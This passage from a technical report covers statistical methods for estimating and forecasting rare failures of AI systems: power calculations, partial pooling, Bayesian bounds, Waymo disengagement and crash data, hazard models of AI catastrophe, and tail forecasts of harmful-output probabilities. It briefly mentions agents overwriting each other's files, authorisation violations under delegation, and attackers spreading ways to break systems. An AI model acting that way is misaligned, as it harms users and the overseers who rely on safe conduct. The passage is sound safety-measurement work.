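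The number of runs needed depends on how rare the failures are. If the outer two models fail once in 1,000 runs, detecting the doubling takes about 49,000 runs and detecting the 25% rise takes 614,000. If they fail once in a million, both numbers are a thousand times larger. A common rule of thumb is ten failures per fitted parameter, or 30 for a quadratic, but 30 failures are enough to detect the doubling slightly less than half the time.

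A significant bend is also not enough to show that the failure rate rises and then falls. Rates of 10, 20 and 22 per 1,000 bend on the log scale but never fall. With 65 failures, a rate that really doubles and then halves will show both a significant rise and a significant fall only about 44% of the time. Detecting both 80% of the time takes about 125 failures.

### When failures cluster

All these numbers assume Poisson variation. If failures are overdispersed, with a variance φ times the mean, φ times as many failures are needed. When failures arrive in bursts of ten, as in the earlier example of a user repeating a trick, φ is 10, and detecting the doubling takes about 650 failures. The rule of three then applies to bursts, so after 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit is 3 bursts, or 30 failures, per 10,000 runs.

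Repeated attempts at the same task cause similar trouble, because some tasks are harder than others. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a beta-binomial model for test results, in which the success probability varies between tasks according to a beta distribution. If each task has m attempts and the correlation between attempts at the same task is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

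1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 attempts at each of 200 tasks and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the 10,000 runs give about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. If every model attempts the same tasks, some of this extra variation cancels when the analyst compares the models.

### Five models are five points

A model's failure rate depends partly on details of training that have nothing to do with compute, such as the mix of data or the random starting values. The analyst can represent these details with a separate deviation uᵢ for each model:

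log rate of model i = f(xᵢ) + uᵢ,

where the deviations have standard deviation τ. The variance of the second difference then becomes

1/a + 4/b + 1/c + 6τ².

Extra runs shrink the first three terms but not 6τ². Suppose τ is 0.3, so a typical model fails about a third more or a quarter less often than the curve implies. Then 6τ² is 0.54, and the standard error of D cannot go below 0.73. Even with unlimited runs, the developer would detect a doubling followed by a halving only 47% of the time, and a rise and then a fall by a factor of 1.25 only 9% of the time.

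Training several models at each compute level divides the last term by the number of models per level. With three models per level, or nine in total, the developer could detect the doubling with 80% power from about 245 failures. Detecting the smaller bend would take at least 22 models per level, or 66 in total.

Forecasts have the same problem. The five models in the previous section lay almost exactly on a quadratic. The table uses their compute levels and failure rates to show how far the true odds of failure at 10²⁸ FLOP could be from a quadratic's forecast. It gives this distance as a factor in either direction, with 95% confidence.

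| Total runs on five models | If models lie exactly on the curve | If τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.0 | 13 |
| 1 million | 1.08 | 10.4 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 10.4 |

If τ is 0.3 and the forecast is 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 9.5%, and increasing the number of runs from a million to a billion would not narrow that range. Using four models at each compute level would reduce the factor from 10.4 to 3.2. The table also assumes that the analyst knows τ and that a quadratic is the right curve. An analyst who has to estimate τ from the scatter of five models around a quadratic has only two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.3. If that estimate is 0.3, the factor grows from 10.4 to about 170.

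Models count separately only if developers trained them separately. Versions saved during one training run share most of their deviation, as do products built on the same base model. For example, Michaelov and Bergen's 64 combinations of size and training stage came from eight training runs.

A developer can still get more information from each model by testing it with hints. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests models on the same questions with different amounts of hints, then fits one six-parameter curve to accuracy as a function of compute and hints. In 17 of 19 comparisons, its average forecast of the largest model's accuracy without hints beat the baseline. Hints are most useful when small models fail almost every question and their scores without hints show no trend. But a model whose training went unusually well will probably do better at every level of hints, so hints cannot average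 out its deviation from the trend.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) argues that adding tasks to an agent leaderboard averages out only the errors tied to particular tasks. Averaging out differences between benchmarks requires more benchmarks, and the same is true of scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent.

### Borrowing from other models

With so few models, an analyst will want to use results from other families. Partial pooling does this by estimating each family's curve as a compromise between the curve fitted to its own data and the average curve across all families. The less data a family has, the further its estimated curve moves toward the average.

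Suppose a new family's log failure rate changes by −0.2 per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.3. Other families average −0.5, and their true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2. Weighting each number by 1 over its variance gives 11.1 for the family's own estimate and 25 for the average. The pooled slope is

(11.1 × −0.2 + 25 × −0.5) / 36.1 = −0.41,

with a standard error of 0.17, a little over half what it was.

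This gain depends on how similar the families are. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares the average effect of model size on benchmark performance with how much that effect varies across benchmarks, model families and other conditions. It finds a ratio of 1.12 and concludes that an average scaling law would be misleading. If the slopes in the example varied that much, with a standard deviation of 0.45, the pooled slope would be −0.29 with a standard error of 0.25, so data from the other families would add little.

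The spread between families is hard to estimate from three or four of them. Partial pooling can help with variances too. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) uses it to stabilize each method's variance estimate in small samples without assuming that all methods have the same variance. An analyst could treat τ the same way, letting each family have its own value but pulling extreme estimates toward the rest.

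Pooling results across model families cannot replace a missing comparison between them. If one family has been tested only on coding tasks and another only on medical questions, with no model or scaffold in common, a hierarchical model will still estimate which family fails less often. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* warns that such an estimate rests on the prior, because the data do not connect the two groups.

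Littlewood and Strigini also question judging new software by its developer's record, because the new product may differ in some important way from the old ones and they know of no convincing way to measure similarity. Even if the products were similar, a short record would be weak evidence. If n past products all met their target and the analyst starts with no opinion about the chance of success, the probability that the next will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For five past models that is 6/7, which leaves a one in seven chance that the next model misses its target.

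A prior on curvature also adds information, and it works like the smoothing penalty in the previous section. Suppose the estimate of D from three models is −1.386 with a standard error of 0.495, as expected from 65 failures when the rate doubles and then halves. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 barely changes the estimate, to −1.31, but a standard deviation of 0.5 roughly halves it, to −0.70. The tighter prior is reasonable if curves for similar failures in other model families rarely bend that much. If it is chosen only to make the curve smooth, it could hide a reversal like those seen in some inverse scaling tasks.

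### Conservative Bayesian bounds

A full prior requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few developers can justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) assume only that an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and that the rate cannot be lower than a very small physical limit. They then find the prior that fits these beliefs and gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

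To claim that the rate is below p after n miles without a failure, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. The odds that the claim is true are then

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

In their example, the claim is that self-driving cars cause no more deaths than human drivers, who caused 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. The goal is a death rate 100 times lower. The same evidence leads to very different conclusions depending on whether the prior belief is strong or weak.

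| Confidence before driving that the car meets the goal | Confidence in the claim after 275 million miles without a death | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 69 million |
| 10% | 68% | 476 million |

The classical requirement, 275 million miles, lies between the two. A company can cut its testing by three-quarters if it can justify the 90%, for example with a simple and thoroughly verified backup system that stops the car. Otherwise, it has no basis for using the smaller figure.

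The advantage of strong prior confidence disappears when failures occur. Zhao and colleagues find that, after one death, claiming a rate below 0.412 per 100 million miles takes 3.9 billion miles with a strong prior and 1.15 billion with a flat one. A death is about 38 times as likely at the claimed rate as at the goal, so one death greatly weakens the belief that the car meets the goal.

They also calculate how evidence from one version affects the amount of testing the next one needs. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch, because the 90% confidence in the goal applied only to the old version.

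Cautious assumptions can still give overly favourable answers, because the worst-case prior for one claim, such as an upper limit on the failure rate, may be too favourable for another, such as the expected rate. Missing detail in the records can also mislead. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. They show that when the records count failures without giving their type, even an analysis meant to be conservative can dangerously overstate the software's reliability.

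According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who suspects that test results are correlated will eventually lose confidence as tests without failures accumulate, because strongly correlated tests would also produce a long streak without failures. A few isolated failures can restore confidence, because they are evidence against strong correlation.

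### Proving very low rates

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The results below are for three kinds of failure, at 95% confidence.

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
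| Measure that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row comes from the rule of three. In the middle row, estimating the rate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures, whatever the rate, so rarer failures take more miles to measure. Showing a 5% reduction in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

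Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, which would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and 400 years for the 8.8 billion. Fleets have since grown, and Mengesha and colleagues estimate the industry's total for 2025 at 187 million miles. At that rate, the industry would cover the smaller distance in about a year and a half, but the larger one would still take 47 years. Combining miles from different companies also assumes that their cars are equally safe.

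Littlewood and Strigini considered a stricter standard, which requires some aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Under their ignorance prior, a system has an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure only if it has already done so for a billion hours in testing, which would take one machine about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge can make up for less testing only if it is nearly as strong as the conclusion. For example, to claim a median of a million hours to failure after 1,000 hours of testing, an assessor essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

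Fixing each fault as it appears does not avoid the limit. Littlewood and Strigini examined one command and control system and found that its estimated mean time to failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew almost 12-fold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later repairs remove faults that rarely caused failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, and deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They argue that doubts about the test itself now matter more, including whether it reliably detects failures. Suppose a developer thinks an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be negligible or 1 in 1,000, and that there is a 1% chance the grading program misses every failure. After 100,000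 clean runs, the developer's probability that the rate is 1 in 1,000 falls from 50% to about 1%. After 100 million, it is still about 1%, because a grader that misses every failure would report clean runs whether or not the agent was safe.

### Catastrophes that have never happened

For a catastrophe with no past cases, some modellers assume a hazard. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does so to study how long two rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development. In Gan's model, capability F runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard of catastrophe per month is

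λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the hazard of using systems with capability F. The term k(F) × dF/dt is the hazard of training stronger systems with unknown properties, and is proportional to how fast capability grows. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards.

At full speed, raising capability from 0 to 1 takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4 = 1.386, half from the level of capability and half from its growth. If development took twice as long but safety knowledge at each level stayed the same, the half from the level would double to 1.386, while the half from growth would stay at 0.693 because it accrues per unit of capability gained. The total would be 2.08, a probability of 87.5%. But in Gan's model the extra time also produces safety knowledge, and a year of safety research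 at the normal pace cuts the hazard at every later level by 64%, so delay can raise or lower the total hazard.

The 75% is an input to this model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about AI. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, which makes the hazard per unit of capability proportional to e^(2.197F) on the full-speed path. Gan then sets the multiplier to 0.381 so that the total hazard is 1.386. A target of 25% would give a curve of the same shape with a multiplier of 0.079.

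Gan describes the numbers as a scenario and also reports results for a 25% target. With the scenario's own risks applied to the agreement and a baseline monitoring cost, cooperation can work from month 6.1 to month 10.4 of a pause under the 75% target, but only until month 0.1 under the 25% target.

We cannot yet use failure data to choose between these targets. The modelled hazard begins at F = 0, so earlier years without a catastrophe add no exposure. By the rule of three, even one complete passage from 0 to 1 without a catastrophe would only put a 95% upper limit of 3 on the cumulative hazard, which corresponds to a 95% probability of catastrophe. It also could not separate h from k, because any two combinations with the same cumulative hazard make a passage without a catastrophe equally likely. Separating them would require several passages at different speeds, with catastrophes in some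 of them.

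## Following the failure rate through a deployment

Testing a finished model gives one failure rate. A system in use keeps failing while its developer repairs it and its users come and go, so the rate and the exposure both change over time. The standard model for such records is the nonhomogeneous Poisson process. It gives unit i, which could be a car or a customer's account, the event intensity

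λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is the unit's use on day t and λ₀(t) is the baseline, the failure rate per unit of use on that day. All units share the baseline. The number of failures in any period follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the intensity added up over the period, and the numbers in separate periods are independent.

Suppose the baseline is 0.2 failures per 1,000 miles and a car drives 100 miles a day. Its intensity is 0.02 failures per day, or one failure every 50 days on average. If the baseline then halves while the car's daily mileage doubles, the intensity stays at 0.02 per day, even though the car fails half as often per mile.

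To estimate the baseline, the analyst picks the curve that maximises the log-likelihood,

(sum of log λᵢ(t) over all failures) − (expected number of failures over all units).

The first part raises a curve's score when the curve is high at the times failures happened, and the second lowers the score when the curve is high during use without failures. Cars that never failed appear only in the second part, so leaving them out would make the estimated rate too high.

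### Three curves from software reliability

Engineers who test conventional software have long used a few simple formulas for the baseline. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) applies three of them to self-driving cars. In the table, Λ₀(t) is the baseline added up from the start to day t. All parameters are positive, and θ₂ and θ₃ are below 1 in the Gompertz form.

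| Form | Cumulative baseline Λ₀(t) | Rate λ₀(t) | Possible shapes | Total if use never stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musa–Okumoto | (1/θ₁) ln(1 + θ₁θ₂t) | θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t) | Falls | Unlimited |
| Gompertz | θ₁[θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₃] | θ₁ (ln θ₂)(ln θ₃) θ₂^t θ₃^(θ₂^t) | Falls, or rises and then falls | θ₁(1 − θ₃) |
| Weibull | θ₁[1 − exp(−θ₂t^θ₃)] | θ₁θ₂θ₃ t^(θ₃−1) exp(−θ₂t^θ₃) | Falls, or rises and then falls | θ₁ |

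The Weibull rate rises first if θ₃ is above 1. For the Gompertz form, the logarithm of the rate has the slope

ln θ₂ × (1 + θ₂^t ln θ₃),

which is zero when θ₂^t = −1/ln θ₃. Since θ₂^t starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, it reaches that value after the start only if −ln θ₃ is greater than 1. The rate therefore rises first if θ₃ is below 1/e, or 0.368, and otherwise only falls.

None of the three forms can represent a failure rate that falls and then rises, so an analyst who uses only these forms cannot detect when a system improves for a year and then gets worse.

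The last column gives the expected number of failures for a unit that gets one unit of use per day forever. A finite total suits software with a fixed set of bugs that engineers remove one by one. It also implies that the failure rate per mile eventually falls to practically zero. This is a strong assumption for a system that keeps encountering new roads or users, and it affects forecasts far more than it affects the fit to past data.

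### Splines for a count that can only rise

The cumulative number of failures can never fall, but the failure rate can go up and down. Monotone splines, or I-splines, build both facts into the curve. Each piece γₗ(t) starts at zero and rises over part of the period, and the cumulative baseline is a weighted sum of the pieces,

Λ₀(t) = β₁γ₁(t) + β₂γ₂(t) + …, with every weight βₗ ≥ 0.

A sum of rising curves with non-negative weights must rise. The rate is the slope of this sum. Each curve adds a hump to the rate, and the height of the hump depends on the curve's weight.

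In the simplest version, each piece rises in a straight line between two knots. With three periods of 100 days and weights of 20, 5 and 15, the cumulative baseline reaches 20, then 25, then 40. The daily rate is 0.20 in the first period, 0.05 in the second and 0.15 in the third. Hong, Min and colleagues use smoother pieces made from cubic polynomials. They place the inner knots so that equal numbers of failures fall between them, and choose the number of knots by AIC.

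The spline is more flexible than the Gompertz form but has more parameters to estimate, so its errors were larger on data simulated from a curve that the Gompertz form fits perfectly. When the true curve changed slope several times, the Gompertz estimates had larger errors than the spline's, and those errors barely shrank as the simulated fleet grew.

### Four companies in California, 2017 to 2019

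Hong, Min and colleagues fitted these curves to the disengagement records of Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox from 1 December 2017 to 30 November 2019. Every car had a test driver who could take over. The companies reported the date of each disengagement but only monthly mileage for each car, so the study spreads each month's miles evenly over its days. The AIC columns show how far each curve's AIC is above the lowest for that company, so 0 marks the best curve.

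| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles | Musa–Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2.71 million | 13.6 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1.28 million | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 191,000 | 20.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98,000 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The spline has a much better AIC for Waymo and Pony AI, but makes little difference for the other two. AIC somewhat overstates the spline's advantage because it penalizes the number of coefficients but not the search over numbers of knots.

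The best simple curve for Cruise stays near 0.23 disengagements per 1,000 miles for the first two months, then falls to 0.05 by the end. Zoox's best curve is a constant 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.77. Pony AI's falls from around 10 to 0.1. That hundredfold improvement depends heavily on two cars, which drove about 10 miles a day and accounted for all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days.

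How Waymo's failure rate changed over the two years is less clear than the study suggests. The Gompertz parameters that Hong, Min and colleagues publish (θ₁ = 102.25, θ₂ = 0.9975, θ₃ = 0.162) give a rate that rises from 0.076 to 0.094 by day 239, in late July 2018, and then falls to 0.056. Their description is different: a rate that starts near 0.1 and decreases over the whole period. The 95% interval for θ₃ runs from 0.03 to 0.53, which includes values that would give a steady fall, and the Musa–Okumoto curve, which cannot rise, fits almost as well as the Gompertz. These fits therefore don't show whether Waymo's rate rose first. A rise and then a fall would help explain why Pan and colleagues found no clear trend when they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of Waymo's monthly rates.

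The study also tests for frailty, meaning that some cars are more prone to failure than others after allowing for mileage. It multiplies each car's intensity by a random factor with a mean of 1 and estimates the factor's variance. The estimate was 0.02 for Zoox and practically zero for the others, and no p-value was below 0.84. However, Cruise had only one disengagement for every two cars, so few that the test would miss moderate differences.

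Failure rates can vary from month to month even when the cars in a fleet are alike. Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much around the trend as a Poisson model allows, and Pony AI's three times as much. Cruise and Zoox had only about 10% extra variation. Waymo and Pony AI are also the two companies for which the spline fits much better. Both results would follow if a software update or a change of routes made a whole fleet better or worse for a month or two, or if the trend had bends that a straight line misses. A frailty factor that is fixed for each car cannot capture either of these effects.

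### Intervals for the whole curve

Ordinary standard errors do not work for the spline, because some of its weights may be exactly zero, their lower limit. Hong, Min and colleagues use a form of the bootstrap in which they give every car a random weight, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, then choose the knots and fit the spline again. They repeat this thousands of times, and the variation among the curves shows how much the result depends on particular cars. Every car stays in every fit, whereas resampling the fleet could leave some out.

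Each day's interval covers the middle 95% of these curves on that day. A band for the whole period has to be wider, because a curve could fall outside on any of many days. The study widens the daily intervals until 95% of the curves stay inside them every day. If a simple formula's curve also stays inside this band, the data do not rule out the formula.

All three simple curves stayed inside the band for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox. This is limited support for them, because a band that has to cover the whole period can be wide enough to include curves that fit clearly worse. Waymo's AIC, for example, strongly favours the spline. Pony AI's band is very wide because changing the weights of its two early cars moves the entire curve. In simulations, the bands contained the true curve less often than they should unless the fleet had more than about 200 cars, and only Cruise had a fleet that large.

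Weighting cars at random treats them as independent. If an update affects every car at once, its effect appears in every bootstrap curve as part of the baseline. The intervals can then describe those two years fairly well and still be too narrow for a forecast, because the next two years will have different updates.

### Driverless crashes since then

Those records cover supervised test cars at an early stage. Waymo now runs a driverless taxi service, where crashes are the most important events. On its *Waymo Safety Impact* page, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates a rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, the rates are 0.29 for Waymo and 1.61 for human drivers.

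Waymo adjusts the human estimates to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report. It also weights each city's streets by how much Waymo's cars use them. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, supports the direction of the result. It examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers', as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports.

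Waymo's successive updates show how its failure rate changed as its exposure grew. The figures are reductions relative to human drivers, and each row includes the miles in the rows above it.

| Data through | Driverless miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployed | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 171 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
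| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The last two columns barely change, so injury crashes grew roughly in proportion to miles. The apparent progress in the serious-injury column is based on very few crashes, since the percentages imply a total of only about three in every row. The latest 100 million miles apparently added none. If the earlier rate of three per 171 million miles had continued, there would have been a 17% chance of seeing none over that distance. The count may also still rise, because Waymo needs police reports to classify these crashes and marks some as unknown until the reports arrive.

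Cumulative figures also respond slowly to recent changes. Tucson.com's *Data* (2026) gives Waymo's injury rate in Phoenix through December 2025 as 0.58 per million miles, over 68.6 million miles. By June it was 0.56 over 92.1 million. Those rates correspond to about 40 and 52 crashes, so about 12 occurred in the latest 23.5 million miles, a rate of 0.51 per million. The 95% Poisson interval for that rate is 0.26 to 0.89. A developer who wants to notice a change should calculate the rate for each new period, though that rate will be much less precise than the cumulative one.

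Crash rates also depend on where the miles are driven. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while its own rate is only 1.2 times as high. Waymo's improvement over human drivers also varies by type of crash. Its injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, but its front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% less frequent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type of crash that falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of crashes. Front-to-rear crashes fell by less than the total, so they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so better software may do little to prevent some of those that remain.

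The new data also illustrate the risk of assuming a finite total number of failures. Waymo's Gompertz curve, extended to June 2026, gives about 0.2 disengagements per million miles. That is below the current rate of injury crashes, even though test drivers used to take over many times for each crash that hurt someone. The two rates come from different cars on different roads, but the comparison suggests that the curve falls much too fast after the period it fits.

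### When failures are not proportional to use

All the models in this section so far make expected failures proportional to exposure. An exposure exponent γ relaxes this:

expected failures = c × exposure^γ.

Doubling the exposure multiplies expected failures by 2^γ and the failure rate by 2^(γ−1). With γ = 0.5, doubling the exposure leads to 41% more failures and a 29% lower failure rate. To estimate γ, the analyst fits the coefficient of log exposure instead of using an offset, which fixes the coefficient at 1.

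Two observations are enough to calculate a value. For Zoox and Waymo,

γ = ln(224 / 58) / ln(2,710 / 97.8) = 1.351 / 3.322 = 0.41.

If Poisson variation were the only source of uncertainty, the 95% interval would be about 0.32 to 0.49, well below 1. That isn't enough to conclude that a company's cars learn from experience, so that each doubling of miles cuts the disengagement rate by a third.

The calculation assumes that c is the same for both companies, and there is no reason to expect that. They had different software and drove different routes. A disengagement also depends on when a test driver decides to take over, and one company may tell its drivers to step in earlier. The data would look the same if γ were 1 and Zoox's c were seven times Waymo's. Other pairs of companies give different values of γ: 0.50 for Cruise and Waymo, 0.67 for Pony AI and Cruise, and −0.45 for Zoox and Pony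 AI. Taken literally, the last value means that driving more reduces the total number of disengagements.

Zoox's own history is also evidence against learning. If its total disengagements had grown as cumulative miles to the power 0.41, 75% of them would have occurred in the first half of its miles. Its fitted disengagement rate is constant, which implies that about half did.

A learning effect shows up when we compare a system with its own past. The command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined had its 130th failure after almost 12 times as much testing as its 40th, which gives γ = ln(130/40) / ln 12 = 0.47. This is close to the value for Zoox and Waymo, but it describes one system while engineers were repairing it. Waymo's injury crashes in Phoenix rose from 40 to 52 as miles grew by 34%, which gives γ = 0.89. The uncertainty in the 12 new crashes alone means γ could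 be from about 0.5 to 1.4.

### Why the exponent might differ from 1

Repairs push γ below 1, because heavy use reveals faults sooner and the system is then fixed for later users. Retraining on past failures has the same effect. So does adding easier requests, even if the system doesn't change. Suppose a chatbot's first million monthly sessions produce 20 failures. If the next million are routine questions that produce 10, doubling the use raises failures from 20 to 30, and γ is 0.58. If the next million instead come from users with harder requests and produce 40, failures triple and γ is 1.58.

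Attackers can also push γ above 1. A system with more users has more people looking for ways to break it and more people to copy a method that works. Until the developer blocks each new method, the resulting failures could grow with the square of the number of users.

Agents working alongside one another create a similar problem, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Suppose each agent fails 0.1 times a month on its own, and each pair has 0.001 conflicts a month, such as one overwriting the other's files.

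| Agents | Failures on their own | Pairs | Conflicts | Total | γ from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4,950 | 5 | 15 | |
| 1,000 | 100 | 499,500 | 500 | 600 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 49,995,000 | 49,995 | 50,995 | 1.93 |

A developer who estimated γ from the first two rows would forecast about 24,000 failures for 10,000 agents, less than half the true number. A constant exponent is only an approximation that holds over the range of use in the data. The table's figures apply when every agent can interfere with every other. A developer can prevent this by giving small groups of agents their own workspaces.

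Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which authorisation violations increased as agents delegated work through more levels. In other experiments, agents built on the same model tended to fail together, which makes one agent a poor check on another. But Pan and colleagues know of no long-term field record of agent failures that includes exposure and the connections between agents, so nobody can yet estimate γ for deployed multi-agent systems.

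### Separating growth from improvement

The time trend and the exponent γ can be impossible to tell apart, even within one system. Suppose use grows by exactly 10% a month and failures by 5%. One explanation is a γ of 0.51 and no change in the system over time. Another is a γ of 1 and a failure rate that falls by 4.5% a month. Both fit every month perfectly, and more months of the same growth would not distinguish them.

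If a new customer increases use tenfold overnight, the forecast is 3.2 times as many failures under the first explanation and ten times as many under the second. If use stops growing, failures stay level under the first and decline by 4.5% a month under the second.

To separate them, the analyst needs use to change independently of the calendar. Holidays and outages provide some variation. Launching in different regions on different dates provides more, because the analyst can compare regions with the same software but different growth. Each region should have its own c to avoid the Zoox and Waymo mistake. The changes in use also have to be large. At 80% power, distinguishing a γ of 0.8 from 1 takes about 1,760 failures if use doubles between two periods, but only about 310 if it grows tenfold.

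### Errors in measured exposure

Random errors in the exposure record pull the estimated γ towards zero, just as errors in a capability index flatten the slope fitted against it. In a month when the record overstates use, failures look too few for that much use, and in a month when it understates use, they look too many. If the logarithm of true exposure has variance V across months, and independent errors add a variance of e², the estimate is on average about

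γ × V / (V + e²).

If true use varies by about 30% from month to month and the record is typically off by 20%, the factor is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.04) = 0.69, so failures exactly proportional to use would appear to have a γ of 0.69. A plot of the failure rate against recorded use would slope downwards for the same reason, and could be mistaken for evidence that the system becomes safer as its use grows. If use varied enough to raise V to 1, the same errors would reduce γ by only 4%.

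A second record of use, such as billing data alongside server logs, can correct this if its errors are independent of those in the first. The covariance between the logarithms of the two records then estimates V. In the example, the covariance would be about 0.09 and the variance of the first record's logarithm is 0.13, so dividing the estimated γ by 0.09/0.13 brings it back to 1.

If the record misses 30% of use every month, the estimate of c changes but the estimate of γ does not. The estimate of γ is too high when the record misses a larger share of use as the system grows, because true use grew faster than measured use.

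When γ is estimated from only two periods, a single mistake can raise or lower it. The national crash reports and mileage that Mengesha and colleagues compiled for 2024 and 2025 give a γ of 0.54. Their two estimates of Waymo's share of the mileage would separately give 0.46 and 0.74, without adjusting for changes in the cars or in where they drove.

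## Forecasting rare failures at larger scale

Even if failures grow in proportion to use, a small test may not contain any to extrapolate from. When a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 queries and sees no failures, the result is still consistent, by the rule of three, with about 300 failures in the first 100,000 queries after release. A pass also shows little about how close the chatbot came to failing. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so a query that got a safe answer may have had a 5% chance of getting a harmful one. Jones and colleagues use such probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

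### Why a few queries carry most of the risk

A developer can estimate a query's elicitation probability by running the query many times and counting the bad answers. If the bad answer is one specific text, the developer can instead multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token in that text. The table shows an invented test of 1,000 queries.

| Queries | Elicitation probability | Average | Expected failures if each is asked once |
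|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Below 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.009 |
| 90 | 0.01% to 1% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 9 | 1% to 5% | 2% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.05 |

The expected total across the 1,000 queries is 0.33 failures, and there is a 72% chance of seeing none. In 100,000 queries, the same mix would produce about 33 failures. Ten of the 1,000 queries account for 70% of the expected failures, so the forecast depends mostly on them.

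A larger deployment will also include queries worse than any in the test. Among 100,000 queries, about 100 will be at least as bad as the worst one in the test. The developer therefore needs to know how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

### Fitting a line to the tail

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one in n queries meets or exceeds. In the example, the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least Q(100) = 0.01, and the top 0.1% have at least Q(1,000) = 0.05. The developer wants to know Q(100,000), the minimum for the top 0.001%.

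Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. Like the log-odds, the score increases with p and can take any value. They then assume that in the upper tail, the logarithm of the survival S(ψ), the fraction of queries scoring above ψ, is a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families. For one of these, the Gumbel family, log survival is nearly linear in the tail. Elicitation scores need not belong to this family, so Jones and colleagues check the assumption against data.

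Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each of the m test queries and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and give the i-th highest an estimated survival of i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a and b by least squares, with log survival as the outcome.
4. Find the score at which the line reaches a survival of 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

For the last step, write q for the score that one query in n reaches. Then log(1/n) = aq + b, and since log(1/n) = −log n,

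q = −(log n + b) / a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−q)).

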